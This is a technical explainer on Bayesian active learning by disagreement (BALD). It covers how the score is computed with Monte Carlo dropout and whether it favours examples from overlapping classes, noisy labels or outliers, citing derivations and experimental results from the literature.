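# When uncertainty-based active learning selects outliers: BALD under class overlap and label noise

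## What is active learning, and which examples count as hard, noisy or outlying?

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. It suits problems where raw data are plentiful but labeling takes a lot of work, such as speech recognition. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that marking up a recording word by word takes ten times the recording's length. Marking up individual sounds can take 400 times its length, or nearly seven hours of a trained linguist's time for one minute of speech. If a classifier trained on a small, well-chosen part of the recordings were as good as one trained on all of them, nobody would need to label the rest.

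One popular family of active learning methods selects the examples the current model is least sure about and sends them to an annotator to label. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) is one of these methods, and it ranks examples by how much several versions of a model disagree about them. But a model can be unsure for different reasons, and only some of them make an example worth labeling.

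### The loop and the learning curve

Most work uses the pool-based setting. The practitioner starts with a few labelled examples and a large set of unlabelled ones, the pool, and can obtain a fixed number of further labels, the label budget. In each round, the practitioner trains a classifier on the labelled examples and scores the pool using a rule called an acquisition function. An annotator then labels the highest-scoring batch, which moves from the pool to the labelled set. The rounds repeat until the budget runs out or the classifier is accurate enough.

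Researchers who test such a rule rarely hire annotators. They take a dataset that already has labels, hide them all, and reveal each one only when the rule selects that example, as *The Speed-up Factor* (Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2026) describes. After every round, they measure accuracy on a separate evaluation set that the rule cannot select from. The simulated annotator therefore repeats any mistakes in the dataset's labels.

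A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of labels, and a good selection rule makes it climb early. Settles shows one for a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. Uncertainty sampling chose the posts to label by picking those on which a single model's prediction was least certain. After 30 new labels, the classifier's accuracy was 0.810, compared with 0.730 when posts were chosen at random, and uncertainty sampling stayed ahead throughout the first 100 labels.

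Such a curve is meaningful only in comparison with random labelling, which draws examples uniformly from the pool. This baseline needs no model or scoring, and its labelled set mirrors the pool, including how rare the odd cases are. A more sophisticated rule gives up that resemblance, so it is worth using only if it improves accuracy, which is not guaranteed. *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof by Dasgupta that no selection strategy beats random sampling on every problem.

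*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) lists several failures of active learning in ecology. In a comparison of seven rules on long environmental recordings, only margin sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling that picks examples whose two likeliest classes are nearly tied, never beat the baseline. In another study, a purely diversity-based rule needed as many labels as random selection. The review also warns against relying on a single random run, because reported results for random sampling differ by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. A lead of two or three points over one such run is therefore weak evidence that a rule is better than random sampling.

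Kath and colleagues found 306 papers from 2017 to 2024, nearly all from six large AI conferences, that tested a selection method. Of these, 271 showed a learning curve, but only 241 included random sampling, so about a fifth had no random baseline. They also counted 169 papers that compared accuracies at the final budget, some of them alongside a curve. Final accuracies are easy to misread because the gap between methods depends on where the experimenter stops. All methods start from the same labelled set and end with the same one once the pool is empty.

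### Five kinds of example

Words like "hard", "noisy" and "outlier" cover several situations that have little in common. They can be illustrated with a sheet of paper that has circles on the left and crosses on the right, and a classifier that can only separate them with one straight line. In the upper half of the sheet, an empty strip runs between the two groups. Lower down, the strip disappears and the circles and crosses are mixed. One point deep among the circles is labelled "cross" because an annotator made a mistake. Another point sits alone near the top edge, far above both groups but in line with the strip. At the bottom of the sheet, well below everything else, thirty points form a tight chessboard, with circles on the black squares and crosses on the white, and the classifier's line runs through the middle of it.

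The first kind of example is a learnable point near the boundary, at the edge of the white strip and close to the current line. A correct label for it is very useful. If the line cuts through the edge of the crosses, one label moves it back into the strip and corrects the predictions for neighbouring points as well. Settles gives an idealised version in which the points lie along a single axis, with all of one class before some threshold and all of the other class after it. A binary search then finds the threshold among 1,000 points with about ten labels, and every other label follows. The number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε with random labelling, but like log(1/ε) with binary search. Much of the hope for active learning rests on such savings, but they depend on cleanly separated classes and correct labels, since one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half.

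Further down the same boundary, in the mixed region, the model is just as uncertain, but a label helps much less. Class overlap means that examples of both classes occur in the same part of the input space, so no classifier can be right every time. The first few labels there help because they show where the mixture changes from mostly circles to mostly crosses. Once the model's boundary runs through that place, another correct label changes almost nothing, because the next point along may well have the opposite label and both labels will be correct.

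The mislabelled circle, by contrast, is an ordinary point with the wrong label. Label noise means recorded labels that differ from the true ones, whether at random or more often on difficult examples. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) sorts hard examples into mislabelled, outlying and atypical ones, and defines mislabelling as a change in the distribution of labels given the inputs that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. An unlabelled pool therefore contains no mislabelled examples, though it can contain examples that an annotator is likely to get wrong. A second, correct label for the circle would repair the damage but add little else, since the surrounding circles already indicate the right class.

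The point near the top edge is an isolated outlier, an example far from most of the data. It lies on the extension of the boundary, so uncertainty sampling may well choose it first. Settles illustrates almost the same situation and concludes that the point's label is unlikely to improve accuracy on the data as a whole, because the point is not representative of other examples. That judgement depends on which examples the classifier will be used on. For example, the first specimen of a rare species is also an isolated point, but a biologist may very much want its label.

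The chessboard represents what *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) calls collective outliers. These are groups of similar examples that differ from the rest of the data and that the model fails to learn, although each example may look normal on its own. The chessboard's labels are correct and follow a simple pattern, but a classifier that separates the classes with a straight line cannot learn it. More labels from the chessboard therefore never help this classifier, though a more flexible one could learn the pattern quickly.

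Karamcheti and colleagues found such groups in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Eight selection methods, including BALD, failed to beat random selection across five models and four datasets. In VQA-2, a standard dataset for the task, the model's confidence in the correct answer stayed low throughout training for about 25–30% of the training examples. Labelling errors were too rare to account for this. Each of the 100 hard-to-learn examples the researchers sampled belonged to a recognisable group, such as questions that require reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it.

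They then deleted the least learnable half of the pool, and active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. The gain was smaller when they deleted a quarter and smaller still when they deleted a tenth, which is good evidence that these examples had been hurting active learning. Deleting them is not a practical fix, however, because identifying them required a model trained on labels for the entire pool.

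### Measuring overlap

Overlap is the easiest of the five to put a number on. Write p₁(x) and p₂(x) for the densities of the two classes, that is, how thickly each class's examples lie around the point x. Penzel and colleagues define the overlap as

ξ = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx,

which is the area that lies under both curves at once. It is 0 when the classes never meet and 1 when they coincide.

The overlap ξ determines the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. If the two classes are equally likely, the best classifier predicts the class with the higher density at each x, and it is wrong whenever the example came from the other class. This contributes ½ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) to the error at each x, and integrating over all x gives ξ/2. *BOLT* (2025) gives a general formula for continuous data, one minus the integral of the larger weighted density, which reduces to ξ/2 in this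 case. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding identity for finite sets of inputs. When one class is more common, each density must be weighted by the frequency of its class, and the error is no longer half the overlap.

In one case that Penzel and colleagues simulate, both classes are normal distributions with variance 0.76, one centred at −1 and the other at 1. By symmetry, the best boundary is at 0. The standard deviation is √0.76, about 0.87, so each centre lies 1/0.87, or about 1.15, standard deviations from the boundary. About 12.5% of each class therefore falls on the wrong side, which is the lowest achievable error. The overlap between the two distributions is twice that, about 0.25. With the same centres, a variance of 0.1 would bring the lowest error below 0.1%, and a variance of 10 would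 raise it to about 38%.

Settles illustrates uncertainty sampling with two round normal clouds whose centres are four standard deviations apart. Training on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling gave an accuracy of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for 30 random labels. By the same arithmetic, the clouds overlap by only about 0.05 and the lowest possible error is about 2%, so nearly every example close to the boundary was learnable.

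Whether classes overlap depends on the features used to describe the data as well as on the things themselves. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. However, a model with more features usually needs more data to fit. Label noise can also look like overlap. If annotators flip 10% of the labels at random in two perfectly separate classes, no classifier can agree with the recorded labels more than 90% of the time, even though it could still match the true labels exactly.

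### Two kinds of uncertainty, two families of method

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the right model is known, because the same input can have different labels. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and in practice researchers estimate it from the disagreement between plausible models. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know the word may give even odds in both cases, but looking it up in a dictionary removes only the uncertainty about its meaning.

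Class overlap and label noise cause aleatoric uncertainty, as *JUCAL* (2026) also classes them, while uncertainty about a learnable boundary point is epistemic. Uncertainty about an isolated outlier is epistemic too, so epistemic uncertainty does not by itself make an example worth labelling. Collective outliers do not fit this division well. When the model class cannot express the pattern, Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the result model uncertainty. They count it as epistemic but note that most methods assume there is none.

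The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less secure than its wide use suggests. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data will remove, but Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition can fail. In Young's construction, all the training data come from one input, where labels are coin flips, while a hidden switch sets the label at a second input. No amount of data from the first input reveals the switch's setting, but a single label from the second does. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) add in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the BALD score, which many researchers treat as the measure of epistemic uncertainty, only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that this estimate can be badly wrong.

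Uncertainty methods choose the examples on which one model is least certain, and disagreement methods such as BALD choose those on which several plausible models disagree. Diversity methods choose examples that together cover the pool. K-center greedy, for example, repeatedly takes the example farthest from everything already selected. In *ActiveAugment*, Videcrantz and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) give the usual reason for wanting diversity, which is that a batch of similar uncertain examples wastes labels.

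In *Specific Emitter Identification via Active Learning*, Wang and Wang (2026) trained classifiers to tell radio transmitters apart by their signals. Selecting examples with BALD did worse than an ordinary neural network on aircraft signals but better than every other method compared on WiFi signals. The researchers said that overlapping classes and noisy samples drew BALD towards outliers and hard cases. Their explanation leaves open whether the score behaves that way and whether K-center greedy is safer.

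## How is the BALD score computed with Monte Carlo dropout?

The BALD score of an unlabelled example is the information its label is expected to give about the model's parameters. Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), used Shannon's information theory to measure how much an experiment teaches. The experimenter begins with a probability distribution over the unknown parameters, and a good experiment narrows it. Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. BALD likewise measures knowledge gained about the parameters, although most people who use it want accurate predictions.

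*Bayesian methods for adaptive models* (MacKay, 1992) examined measures of this kind for active learning, in both interpolation and classification. In active learning, labelling an example counts as an experiment, with the input as its design and the label as its outcome. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) named the score BALD and showed how to compute it for classifiers for which earlier methods had needed crude approximations.

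### Two forms of one score

Write D for the labelled data, θ for the model's parameters, x for a candidate example and y for its unknown label. The posterior p(θ | D) is the probability of each parameter setting in the light of the data. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Lindley's measure, applied to a single label, becomes

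BALD(x) = H[θ | D] − E_y( H[θ | x, y, D] ).

The BALD score is the current entropy of the model's parameters minus their average entropy after the label is known. Since the label is unknown when the score is computed, the average covers all possible labels, each weighted by its predicted probability.

The same quantity is the mutual information between θ and y, which is the average over both of

log [ p(θ, y | x, D) / ( p(θ | D) p(y | x, D) ) ].

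The joint probability on top factors in two ways. Written as p(θ | x, y, D) p(y | x, D), it cancels the label's probability underneath, and the average of what remains is the formula above. Written as p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D), it cancels the parameters' probability instead. (This step relies on the fact that an input without its label says nothing about θ.) What remains is log p(y | x, θ) − log p(y | x, D), and its average is

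BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − E_θ( H[y | x, θ] ).

The first term is now the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is large when the average prediction is uncertain but each model's own prediction is confident. Houlsby and colleagues interpret this as disagreement between parameter settings, hence the "disagreement" in BALD's name.

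The two forms are equal, but only the second is practical for a large model. The first requires the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters, which may number in the millions. This entropy is usually intractable, and estimates of it from samples tend to be biased. In the Gaussian process classifiers that Houlsby and colleagues studied, which place a distribution over whole functions, the number of parameters is infinite and the entropy is not well defined. The first form also needs a new posterior for every candidate and every label it might receive. With 60,000 images and ten classes, that means 600,000 updates before the annotator labels anything. The second form needs only a single posterior, given the current data, and entropies over the classes, which involve ten numbers per prediction.

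### From dropout passes to a ranking

The second form requires a set of plausible models, which dropout can provide with little computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during prediction, when practitioners normally turn it off, so repeated passes over the same image give different answers.

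Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a reason to treat those answers as predictions from different plausible models. They showed that training with dropout before every layer of weights amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Training fits a distribution q over the weights, in which random columns of each weight matrix are zero, to approximate the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. Each pass then uses one draw of the weights from q. They developed this partly because a single network can assign a probability close to 1 to a class for an input far from all its training data, and averaging over many plausible networks makes this less likely. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the method in the same terms and cautions that a finite number of passes adds sampling error.

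Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, combined the two ideas. One round of their method runs as follows:

1. Train the network with dropout on the labelled examples.
2. Pass each pool example through the network T times with dropout on, and record the class probabilities from every pass.
3. Average the T sets of probabilities and compute the entropy of that average.
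4. Compute the entropy of each pass separately and average the T results.
5. Subtract the average entropy from the entropy of the average.
6. Rank the pool by this difference and send the top K examples to the annotator.

If p_tc is the probability of class c in pass t, and p̄_c is its average over the passes, the estimate is

BALD(x) ≈ −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c + (1/T) Σ_t Σ_c p_tc log p_tc.

As T grows, this estimate converges to the mutual information under q, whereas Houlsby and colleagues defined the score under the true posterior. More passes reduce the sampling error but do not reduce any difference between q and the true posterior. With dropout off, all the passes would be identical and every example would score 0.

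In their main experiment, on MNIST handwritten digits, Gal and colleagues started with 20 labelled images and added the 10 highest-scoring images in each of 100 rounds, retraining the network from scratch each time. Top-K selection scores each example independently, so a batch can fill up with near-copies of one informative image, a weakness that *BatchBALD* (2019) addresses.

### Four examples in numbers

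The table shows the calculation for four pool examples with two classes and T = 4. Probabilities are for the first class, and entropies are in nats.

| Four passes | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
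| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |

The "entropy of the average" column is the predictive entropy, which entropy-based uncertainty sampling uses. It is the same for the last three examples because the average prediction is 0.5 in each. BALD distinguishes them by how much the passes disagree. When all four passes give 0.5, every model predicts that the two labels are equally likely. In the last row, each model predicts one label with high confidence, and half of them must be badly wrong.

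The first form of the score gives the same numbers. The four passes in the last row can stand for four equally likely models, which gives an entropy over models of ln 4, or 1.386. If the label is the first class, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the two models that predicted it to 0.45 each and lowers the other two to 0.05 each. The entropy falls to 1.018, a drop of 0.368. The other label produces the same drop, with the two pairs of models swapped. When all four models give 0.5, each label is equally likely under every model, so the models' probabilities stay at one quarter.

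A simple vote would not distinguish the last two rows, because both split two against two. Query by committee, an older method, samples several models and picks the example with the most evenly divided vote. Houlsby and colleagues criticize it for ignoring how confident each model is.

### What a high score means

Many examples with uncertain predictions have low BALD scores. The exact score is 0, for instance, when every plausible model gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5. An example with a high score, however, always has an uncertain average prediction, because the average entropy cannot be negative and the score therefore cannot exceed the predictive entropy.

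Applied writing often blurs this distinction. *Bayesian deep active learning research*, a documentation page for the Baal software library, lists BALD as a function that computes uncertainty and describes sending the "most uncertain" example to the annotator, though it also states correctly that BALD estimates mutual information. Wang and Wang's claim that overlapping classes in their aircraft signals drew BALD towards hard cases needs a similar qualification. On the sheet of circles and crosses, an exact score would favour the mixed region only while plausible models still disagreed about the proportions there, and any point where they agreed on an even mixture would score 0.

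Houlsby and colleagues tested this property on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. They compared BALD with other methods, including maximum entropy sampling, which uses only the predictive entropy and did poorly. On a noise-free chessboard pattern the two rules were equivalent, as the formula implies, because the term BALD subtracts is zero when each model is certain of every label. Maximum entropy sampling also matched BALD on many of the real datasets they tried, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Their classifier was a Gaussian process with a fairly accurate approximation to the posterior, so the results support the score itself more than any dropout version of it.

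With dropout, BALD was only slightly better than predictive entropy on MNIST. Gal and colleagues needed 335 acquired images to reach 5% error with BALD, 355 with predictive entropy and 835 with random selection, averaged over three runs. In a separate comparison at 1,000 labels, predictive entropy was marginally ahead, with 1.74% error against BALD's 1.80%. The subtraction may have made so little difference because handwritten digits are rarely ambiguous. In the active learning tests in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, BALD beat predictive entropy, even though predictive entropy better indicated how much uncertainty would disappear in the long run. The paper's explanation is that BALD tracks how the next label will affect the parameters, which is what matters when choosing the next point to label.

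Gal and colleagues also tested BALD on 900 images of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. After four rounds of 100 images, the network trained on BALD's choices separated malignant from benign lesions better than a network trained on the whole pool. They suggested that BALD might have avoided noisy points, meaning similar images with conflicting labels. The experiment cannot confirm this, because BALD also picked more malignant images than random selection did, and the better class balance could have produced the same gain.

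### What the calculation assumes

The formula is exact only if the passes behave like samples from the posterior. The MNIST network departs from the theory because it applies dropout before its last two layers of weights but not before its convolutional layers, so all of its passes use the same image filters and differ only in how they combine the filters' outputs. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that dropout changes the Bayesian model itself. On benchmarks with a known solution, they found that dropout's predictive posterior gave the true model a probability of zero.

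Inaccurate BALD scores can still identify the best example to label if their order is right. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that dropout compresses the scores into a narrow range, but says they might still be good enough for picking the top example. However, a poor approximation to the posterior can also change the order. Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information they lost by choosing the top example under an approximate score instead of a near-exact one. On a cancer dataset, the loss was about 7.5% with one standard approximation to the posterior and about 42% with another. These figures come from Gaussian processes, and they don't show whether dropout's errors favour overlapping classes.

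BALD also assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the data correctly. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), MacKay calls this dependence a possible "main weakness" of all the criteria he derives. On the chessboard at the bottom of the sheet, for example, a straight-line classifier that uses BALD would still treat each label as evidence about where the line should go.

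Labels must also occur with the probabilities that the model predicts. If the models in the last row of the table describe the true classes but the annotator flips 20% of labels at random, their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the first class become 0.74 and 0.26 for the recorded label. A label then gives only 0.12 nats of information, even to a learner who knows the error rate, while the uncorrected score is still 0.37.

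The first form of the score describes a learner that updates by Bayes' rule. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers often use BALD when the actual update doesn't follow that rule. A dropout network retrained from scratch on ten more images may change more than the score predicts, or hardly at all.

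## Does the estimated score favour examples from overlapping classes?

The exact BALD score is zero where every plausible model predicts an even split, but dropout passes rarely agree exactly. Their predictions vary a little even where the network has already seen many labels. Whether this makes BALD favour overlapping classes depends on how much the predictions vary for different examples and how the formula converts that variation into a score.

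### From scatter to score

With two classes, write p for the average probability of the first class and Var(p) for the variance of that probability across the passes. The entropy of a prediction is H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), and the second derivative of H is −1/(p(1−p)). Now expand H around the average to second order and take the mean over the passes. The first-order term vanishes because the deviations cancel, which leaves

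average entropy ≈ H(p) − Var(p) / (2p(1−p)).

BALD subtracts the average entropy from H(p), so

BALD ≈ Var(p) / (2p(1−p)).

Four passes of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.01, and the formula gives 0.020, the same as the full calculation. For passes of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.32 and the full calculation gives 0.368. The approximation is therefore accurate for small disagreements and too low for this large one.

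The denominator makes it look as though confident predictions get higher scores, but probabilities near 0 or 1 also have less room to vary. A two-class network first computes a logit, z = log(p/(1−p)), and then converts it to a probability. The slope of that conversion is p(1−p), so if the logit has standard deviation s across the passes, Var(p) is about p²(1−p)²s². Substituting this gives

BALD ≈ p(1−p)s²/2.

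With s = 0.5, the score is about 0.031 at p = 0.5 and 0.006 at p = 0.95. If s were the same for every example, BALD would rank the pool by p(1−p), the same order that uncertainty sampling gives when there are two classes. Subtracting the average entropy would change the scores but not their order, so BALD would also favour examples from the overlap region.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive the approximation for any number of classes. They divide each class's variance by its average probability, add up the results and halve the total. With two classes, the variances are equal and this reduces to the formula above. On 7,948 retinal photographs, the approximation ranked examples almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.998, although that network approximated the posterior by a method other than dropout. The approximation is less reliable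 when the probabilities are skewed across passes, which happens most with rare classes. With dropout on a dataset of 100 classes, the approximation was 1.89 times the full score.

According to Toure and Stephens, Smith and Gal (2018) had earlier expanded the logarithm instead of the entropy, which related the score to a variance that counts every class equally, without the division by p(1−p). That version favours examples near p = 0.5 even more strongly. With s constant, an example at p = 0.5 would score about 28 times as high as one at p = 0.95, compared with about five times under the formula above.

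### What exact updating would do instead

An exact posterior does not keep s constant. Suppose a model treats the chance of the first class at one particular input as an unknown number, and has seen n labels there, a share p of them from the first class. Bayes' rule then gives a beta distribution with mean p and variance p(1−p)/(n+1), provided that n also counts the few imaginary labels that the prior is worth. Putting this variance into the approximation gives

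BALD ≈ 1 / (2(n+1)).

Because p cancels, the score after 99 labels is about 0.005 whether they split evenly or 95 to 5. On the logit scale, s² is now 1/((n+1)p(1−p)), which is about five times larger at p = 0.95 than at p = 0.5 because the rarer label has appeared only a few times. This larger variance offsets the smaller slope. A learner of this kind therefore selects examples where it has few labels, whether or not the classes overlap there.

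This is only an illustration, since a real classifier shares information between inputs, and the approximation needs both labels to have appeared several times. But it shows that we should check whether the spread of the logit under dropout falls as labels accumulate, and whether it is smaller where the classes overlap.

A second toy example suggests that the estimated score can favour examples from overlapping classes. In it, 36 hidden units feed the logit, each adding or subtracting 1/12. Dropout removes each unit with probability one half and doubles the contribution of the survivors, as standard implementations do to keep the average unchanged. Each unit then contributes a variance of 1/144, whatever its sign, so s² = 0.25 and s = 0.5. For a clear image, all 36 units add to the logit, so it is 3 and p is 0.95. For an image halfway between two digits, 18 units add and 18 subtract, so the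 logit is 0 and p is 0.5. s is the same for both images, but the difference in p makes the ambiguous one score about five times as high. A smudge that activates none of the units also has p = 0.5, but it scores 0 because every pass gives the same answer.

In this example, dropout gives higher BALD scores to inputs with strong evidence for both classes than to inputs with no evidence for either. The calculation doesn't include the number of labels, so although more training could change the weights, it wouldn't necessarily reduce the spread.

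### Does dropout behave like a posterior?

Ian Osband made a related objection in a 2016 workshop paper. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023) summarises it as the claim that dropout estimates risk, not uncertainty. Here "risk" corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty and "uncertainty" to epistemic uncertainty. If the objection holds for classifiers, it is serious for dropout BALD, because class overlap is a form of risk.

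*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states part of the argument as a lemma. Training minimises the average loss over the dataset, and copying every example 100 times leaves that average unchanged. If the dropout rate and regulariser are fixed, the network therefore ends up with the same weights and the same spread of predictions. The exact learner above treats the copies as new labels, so its score at an input with 9 labels would fall from 0.05 to about 0.0006. The paper calls the lemma "somewhat contrived", and nobody runs active learning by copying data, but it illustrates that the dropout rate, which sets the amount of noise, does not respond to how much data the network has seen.

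Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's original algebra. They considered a single layer of K units that predicts a number, with dropout rate d and target values that average ȳ. After training, the variance of the output across passes is

K d(1−d) ȳ² / (K − Kd + d)².

The variance formula does not include the number of examples or the noise in the targets. They checked this with 500 units and 3,200 targets averaging 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula predicts a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the targets had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 had a much larger effect, increasing the measured variances to 0.214 and 0.249. They did not vary the size of the dataset, so only the algebra supports leaving it out of the formula.

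These results support only half of Osband's claim. The spread did not behave like a posterior, but it barely tracked the risk either. A hundredfold increase in the variance of the targets raised it by less than half at the lower dropout rate, and by even less at the higher one. The spread depended instead on the dropout rate and the size of the output. If a classifier's logit behaved in the same way, s would grow in proportion to the logit, so the score would be 0 at p = 0.5 and highest at about p = 0.92. BALD would then avoid the overlap region. This differs from the 36-unit example because Verdoja and Kyrki assume equal weights, which all push in the same direction and cannot cancel out.

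One reply to Osband is to learn the dropout rate from the data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, analyses this for linear regression. Dropout noise adds a penalty to the fit that grows with the number of examples, while the term that rewards randomness stays the same size. With unlimited data the best dropout rate is therefore zero, and the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point, as it should. The chapter also reports mixed results from tuning the rate this way in deeper networks. In one setting, the training objective was best at a rate of 0.5 even though the network predicted better with no dropout. Concrete Dropout, later work by Gal and others, learns the rate during training. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but note that it gives no guarantee about the remaining error.

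More direct evidence shows that dropout's disagreement can shrink with new data even at a fixed rate. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with a dropout rate of 0.3 on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As the training set grew and accuracy rose, the average dropout BALD score fell, with a correlation of 0.994 between the score and the error. The correlation was 0.997 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 0.73 and 0.79 on two smaller datasets. The average entropy of the individual passes rose on CIFAR-10 over the same range, so more confident predictions cannot easily explain the fall, and the passes must have come to agree more. However, a correlation does not show that the disagreement shrinks by the right amount.

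### Too little variety

Dropout passes also come from one trained network, which limits how different they can be. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) states that the masks make the predictions more diverse but do not explore the possible parameters well enough to represent the posterior. The results also depend heavily on settings unrelated to the example being scored. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found dropout's uncertainty unstable when the dropout rate, training length or network size changed.

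In *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, Pop and Fulop (2018) examined how this affects the labelled set. They repeated the MNIST experiment of Gal and colleagues, with 100 passes per image, and counted the digits that the dropout methods selected. Some digits were heavily over-represented, especially in the first 100 labels. To test whether these were the ambiguous digits, they trained the same network on all 60,000 images and measured its uncertainty on the test set. The over-selected digits were not the ones with high uncertainty, and the extra labels did not make them easier to classify.

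This is some evidence against the idea that the score simply favours examples from overlapping classes. If dropout had been selecting digits that really look alike, a fully trained network should have had trouble with them too. But the comparison was between whole classes, so it would miss a few ambiguous images in an otherwise easy class. Pop and Fulop blame the narrow range of models that one dropout network covers. Combining three dropout networks with different starting weights raised accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

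### The limit on the score

There is also a reason for dropout BALD to score ambiguous examples low. With K classes, the entropy of the average prediction cannot exceed log K, so

BALD ≤ log K − average entropy of the passes.

With two classes, log K is 0.693. If the individual passes have an average entropy of 0.6, the score cannot exceed 0.093, however high the epistemic uncertainty about the example. de Jong and colleagues credit this argument to Wimmer and colleagues (2023) and illustrate it with a small dropout network trained on two artificial classes that separate cleanly on the left and overlap on the right. The average entropy rose to the right, as it should. The BALD score rose beyond the data on the left but not beyond the data on the right, where the network had just as few examples. They count the score on the right as an underestimate of epistemic uncertainty.

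The limit is not necessarily a fault when choosing which examples to label. Suppose a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. One toss shows which it is, and the score is 0.693. Now suppose the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The average entropy is 0.5 and the score is only 0.193. We understand the second coin no better than the first, but a single toss reveals less about it. The limit causes a mistake when the passes agree on an even split without good reason, as they did to the right of the overlapping classes. BALD then skips an example whose label the network could have learned from.

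The limit and the variance approximation come from the same formula and do not contradict each other. In the 36-unit example, the passes give different probabilities for the image halfway between two digits but all give 0.5 for the smudge. Real overlap regions may contain both kinds of example, and the algebra does not determine their proportion.

### Adding noise to the labels

de Jong and colleagues tested the separation of the two uncertainties by shuffling the labels of a growing share of the training images, from none to all, in steps of 10%. Shuffling makes the labels more random without changing the images. The average entropy of the passes should therefore rise, while the BALD score should stay about the same.

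That is roughly what happened with dropout on CIFAR-10. The average entropy rose with the error, with a correlation of 0.93, while the BALD score changed little and had a correlation of 0.27 with the error. The figures for Fashion-MNIST were almost identical. The separation was worse on two smaller datasets. The BALD score had a correlation of 0.95 with the error on recordings of brain activity, where the signals are noisy and there are few examples, and −0.87 on a dataset of wines. These correlations measure how consistently the score changes with the noise, not how much it changes, so a small but steady change would also produce a high value.

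The CIFAR-10 result counts against the assumption that s is constant. Shuffling labels pushes predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes, and a fixed spread in the logits produces the highest BALD scores there, with ten classes as with two. If the logit spread had stayed the same, the score should have risen as the labels got noisier. It stayed nearly level, so the logit spread must have fallen.

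Toure and Stephens ran a similar test with up to half the labels replaced at random. For dropout on Fashion-MNIST, each 1% change in the average entropy came with a change of about 0.1% in the BALD score. For their own approximation to the posterior, which spreads uncertainty through every layer, the figure was below 0.01%. When they instead kept the layers of a pretrained network fixed and made only the last part Bayesian, the BALD score on CIFAR-10 changed by 0.7% to 1.8% for each 1% change in the average entropy. De Jong and colleagues saw the same pattern with an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately from different starting points. The correlation between its BALD score and label noise was 0.31 when they trained the networks from scratch and 0.99 when they fine-tuned pretrained ones. Neither of these pretrained tests used dropout, but they suggest caution about relying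 on BALD to filter out noise in active learning with a pretrained network.

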